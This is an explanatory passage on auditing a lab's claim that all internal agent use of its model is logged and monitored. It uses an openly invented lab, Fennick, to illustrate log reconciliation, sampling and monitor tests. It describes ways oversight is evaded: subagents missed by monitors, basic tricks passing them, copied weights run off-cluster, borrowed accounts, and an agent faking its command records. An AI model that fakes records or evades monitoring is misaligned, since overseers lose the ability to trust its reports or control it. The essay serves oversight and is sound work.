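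Security regulators, by contrast, set a standard in advance and then test directly whether companies meet it. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for the think tank RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American regulatory regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes worked less well when institutional capacity, security requirements, verification or enforcement was weak. In the strictest version they sketch for AI, developers would register, assess themselves, submit a security plan and undergo inspections. Government testers would try to break into their systems, and penalties would rise in steps up to suspending operations. Mitch and colleagues expect this version to achieve the most security and to cost the industry the most.

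A break-in test can show that a control is weak before anybody abuses it, whereas the NSD's lawyers mostly read records of what FBI staff have already done. But RAND's study is mainly about keeping thieves and intruders away from a model. The FBI and NSA staff who ran improper searches had valid accounts, and intelligence overseers have much more experience of checking what authorised users do. Stix and colleagues found that rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides commonly limit access and use inside an organization before it sells anything.

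Private auditors can recruit specialists faster than most governments, and they can examine a company as a whole. They also state how much confidence to place in their conclusions, and intelligence overseers could usefully do the same. But they need the company's cooperation and often its money, so a harsh report could lose them a client, a risk that IPCO's inspectors don't face. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators to keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on what they find. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditing firm's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of America's listed companies.

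Intelligence oversight is the closest match for a claim about who used a model and whether anyone monitored that use, because the overseer has to find out what authorised users did and whether the log is complete. An inspector can still borrow break-in tests from the security regulators and levels of confidence from the auditors.

### Agreeing what the claim means

Fennick AI is an invented lab, and every fact and figure about it here is made up. Its engineers and researchers use an unreleased model, K, to write code and run experiments. Fennick has given its overseer this assurance:

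> We log and monitor all agent use of K and limit it to approved teams.

In October an inspector comes to check whether the lab's claim was true from July to September. We assume she has a legal right to enter the building, read records and question staff.

She starts by asking for facts about the model, including the tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and who can use it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) think labs should disclose these facts, but they concede that outsiders may struggle to verify the answers without access. She therefore treats Fennick's reply as a list of things to check.

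The claim still lacks an exact rule, a unit to count, a full set of those units and a record of each. Before she sees any data, she and Fennick agree in writing on what the claim's words mean.

| Term | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| Session | One task given to an agent, from start to finish, including any restarts. A subagent, which an agent starts to do part of its work, counts as a separate session. Tests of K count too. |
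| Logged | The central log has an entry with the start time, the account, the task and a full transcript |
| Monitored | Monitoring software read the whole transcript within 24 hours |
| Approved team | One of the six teams on the list in force when the session began |

She insists on including subagents and tests because real labs have overlooked both. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and found that the monitoring missed all calls by subagents. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its traffic went unmonitored. But Charnock and colleagues point out that its monitors that read models' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into Hugging Face.

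The inspector also decides in advance what evidence each verdict would require. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) allows three verdicts: contradicted, supported and undecidable. One proven breach contradicts a claim about "all" sessions. To support the claim, the inspector needs evidence that the records captured every session and that every session complied. If a necessary record is missing, the claim is undecidable, and she should name the record.

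Reading a sample of sessions cannot prove a claim about all of them, so she and Fennick agree on a looser test. She will support the claim if the log turns out to be complete and the sample shows that at most about one session in 1,000 could have broken the rule.

### Comparing the log with the computing records

Fennick's log lists 400,000 sessions for the quarter, which used 4 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), an average of ten each. A separate team runs the computing cluster's accounting system. The inspector subtracted training and ordinary chat from that system's records for K, which left 4.12 million chip-hours, enough for about 412,000 sessions at ten chip-hours each. Fennick rents the cluster, and the cloud company's bill matches the accounting system's total.

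The figure of 12,000 missing sessions is an estimate based on the missing computing time. The 120,000 unexplained chip-hours could be 12,000 ordinary sessions, many more very short ones, or a single agent that ran on 60 chips for 83 days, which would be far more alarming. The accounting system's daily totals show that the missing time rises and falls from day to day, so one agent running steadily all summer is unlikely.

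She checks the computing records for time that matches no log entry, then checks the log for entries that match no computing time, because duplicate entries would make the gap look smaller than it is. She finds no duplicates, but if there had been 5,000 of average size, the log would have accounted for 50,000 chip-hours too many, and the real gap would have been about 17,000 sessions.

Fennick objects that its log is tamper-evident because each entry contains a code calculated from the one before. Zhao checks the codes and finds them correct, but they can't reveal a session that nobody logged. She cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. The log's codes exposed none of them, while a second log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

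The inspector next tries to find where the missing time went. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab that monitors almost all of its coding agents, with the exceptions mostly in custom-built or local setups. The inspector therefore sorts the missing time by account instead of by date. Most of it belongs to two accounts, one used by the evaluation team and one shared by several engineers. The accounting system shows how long those accounts ran K each day, but not what K was doing.

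Fennick claimed to log every session, so its claim is false if even one of the missing sessions was real, whether or not the agent did anything harmful in it.

### Reading 3,000 sessions

The inspector draws 3,000 sessions from the log at random. She and three colleagues check each one for a full transcript, a monitoring record and an approved team. At ten minutes a session, this takes the four about three weeks. An AI model could have read the sessions faster, but that can be expensive. METR and Redwood Research spent roughly $400,000 on AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries at OpenAI.

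They find no breaches. From a random sample of this size, she can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 400 of the 400,000 logged sessions broke the rule. This limit doesn't cover the 12,000 missing sessions, which couldn't have been in her sample. If all of them were real and broke the rule, the total could be as high as 12,400 breaches, about 3 per cent of all sessions. Reading another 3,000 log entries would roughly halve the limit of 400 but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the missing sessions.

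The check also shows only that the monitoring software read each transcript, not that it would have detected anything wrong. In METR's test at Anthropic, basic tricks reliably got past the monitors, even when the monitors had a warning about the attack. The inspector therefore asks a Fennick engineer to run 20 harmless sessions in which the agent attempts something forbidden, such as opening a dummy file marked as model weights. The monitor flags 16. This does not contradict Fennick's claim, which was only to monitor K, but a reader would want to know that the monitor missed four.

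### Interviews, insiders and notices

She interviews the cluster's administrator, the head of evaluations, two engineers who use the shared account, the person who reviews alerts, and a researcher who left in September. She asks each of them how they would run K if the usual tool were down.

The administrator thinks the missing time comes from crashes. When a session crashes and restarts, the accounting system counts the time for both attempts, but the log counts only the second. The head of evaluations instead attributes the missing time to a script that ran tests of K every night until October. If the central log was slow to respond, the script ran the tests without logging them there.

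If the script skipped the log, some sessions were unlogged and the claim is false. If crashes explain all the missing time, the claim may be true, but the inspector would still have to check that each restart kept the transcript of the first attempt. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10 per cent of agent activity was missing from the transcripts they studied at OpenAI, because of early terminations and resets of the agents' software environments.

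She can't test either explanation, because the cluster deletes its crash records after 14 days and engineers replaced the script in October. The new version starts every session through the usual tool. She watches it run overnight and finds all of its sessions in the log the next morning, but this isn't evidence of what happened in August. She can see from the old code that the script could skip the log, but not how often it did.

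During the visit she gives every employee and contractor an address for messages that Fennick can't read, and asks them to write if they know of anyone using K outside the usual tool or through somebody else's account. Nobody writes. This is weak evidence in Fennick's favor, since people may not know of any such use, may not trust her, or may prefer to wait until she has gone. She keeps the address open for six months.

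Finally, she checks Fennick's incident notices. Fennick filed none that quarter, but the state laws would not have required one for unlogged sessions that hurt nobody. Its internal list of technical faults is more useful. It shows that K's monitor stopped working for nine hours on 14 August. At the average rate, about 1,600 sessions ran in that time, so her sample should include about 12 of them. She finds 11. Their transcripts waited in a queue until the monitor read them that evening, within the agreed 24 hours.

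If her sample had contained no sessions from those nine hours, she would have suspected that somebody had removed them from the list before she drew the sample. If it had contained 11 such sessions with no sign of a delay, she would have doubted the monitoring records.

### The written finding

Fennick reads a draft and may correct factual errors, but it can't change the conclusion. The final version reads:

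> The claim is undecided. From 1 July to 30 September, Fennick's computing records show 120,000 chip-hours of K, equal to about 12,000 average sessions, that match nothing in its log. Fennick has offered two explanations but no longer has the records needed to test them. If any of this time was unlogged agent use, the claim is false. The inspectors read a random 3,000 of the 400,000 logged sessions and found no breach, so they are 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 400 of the logged sessions broke the rule. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 16 of 20 forbidden actions. The inspectors did not look for copies of K outside the main cluster. This finding lapses when Fennick changes how people or programs start sessions, and on 31 March at the latest.

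The missing time comes first because Fennick would prefer to quote the sentence about finding no breach. The expiry date is there because Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. This inspection comes close to AAL-2, the second of their four levels.

The inspector also reports the deletion of the crash records as a failing in itself. She asks Fennick to keep future crash records for a year and to record each restart in the log, and she will repeat the comparison next quarter. If Fennick has lost crash records again by then, she would be entitled to judge it more harshly.

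The inspection has narrowed a vague worry about internal use to two accounts and a deleted set of crash records. An "undecided" verdict may still seem weak after weeks of work, and Fennick's managers may feel they deserve better for cooperating. An overseer with enforcement powers could require Fennick to run all tests through the usual tool until the next inspection, with little disruption to its research.

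### Two ways to pass Fennick by mistake

Suppose Fennick keeps its crash records the next quarter. The gap is again about 120,000 chip-hours, and the inspector matches all of it to restarts with complete transcripts. Another 3,000 sessions contain no breach. Under the test she and Fennick agreed on, she would support the claim, though she could still be wrong.

Somebody may be running K on machines that neither record covers. An engineer may have copied the weights to a second cloud company's machines, perhaps to meet a deadline when the main cluster was full. The log and the cluster's accounts would then agree, because both would omit those sessions.

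To find such a copy, the inspector should check the storage system's records of who downloaded K's weights and trace each download to a machine. She should also ask the finance department for records of every payment to a cloud company, which may reveal a second cluster that an engineer forgot to mention. She can compare the purchase records for Fennick's own chips with the machines in the accounts. This may take some effort, because METR has found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal computing.

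The log could also include every session but contain some false entries. A researcher from an unapproved team might borrow an approved colleague's account, and the session would look proper in the log. Or an agent might fake the record of its commands, as OpenAI's did. Inspectors would not catch these false entries by reading a larger sample of the log.

They could expose the borrowed account by comparing login times with the building's door records. A login from an office desk while the account's owner was on holiday would show that someone else was using it. To find faked commands, the inspector could compare the transcripts of 300 of her 3,000 sessions with records that the agent can't write, such as file server and network gateway logs. If agents were faking commands in 7 per cent of sessions, about 21 of the 300 would contain fakes, and she would probably catch several. She would still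 miss any action that left no trace outside the transcript.
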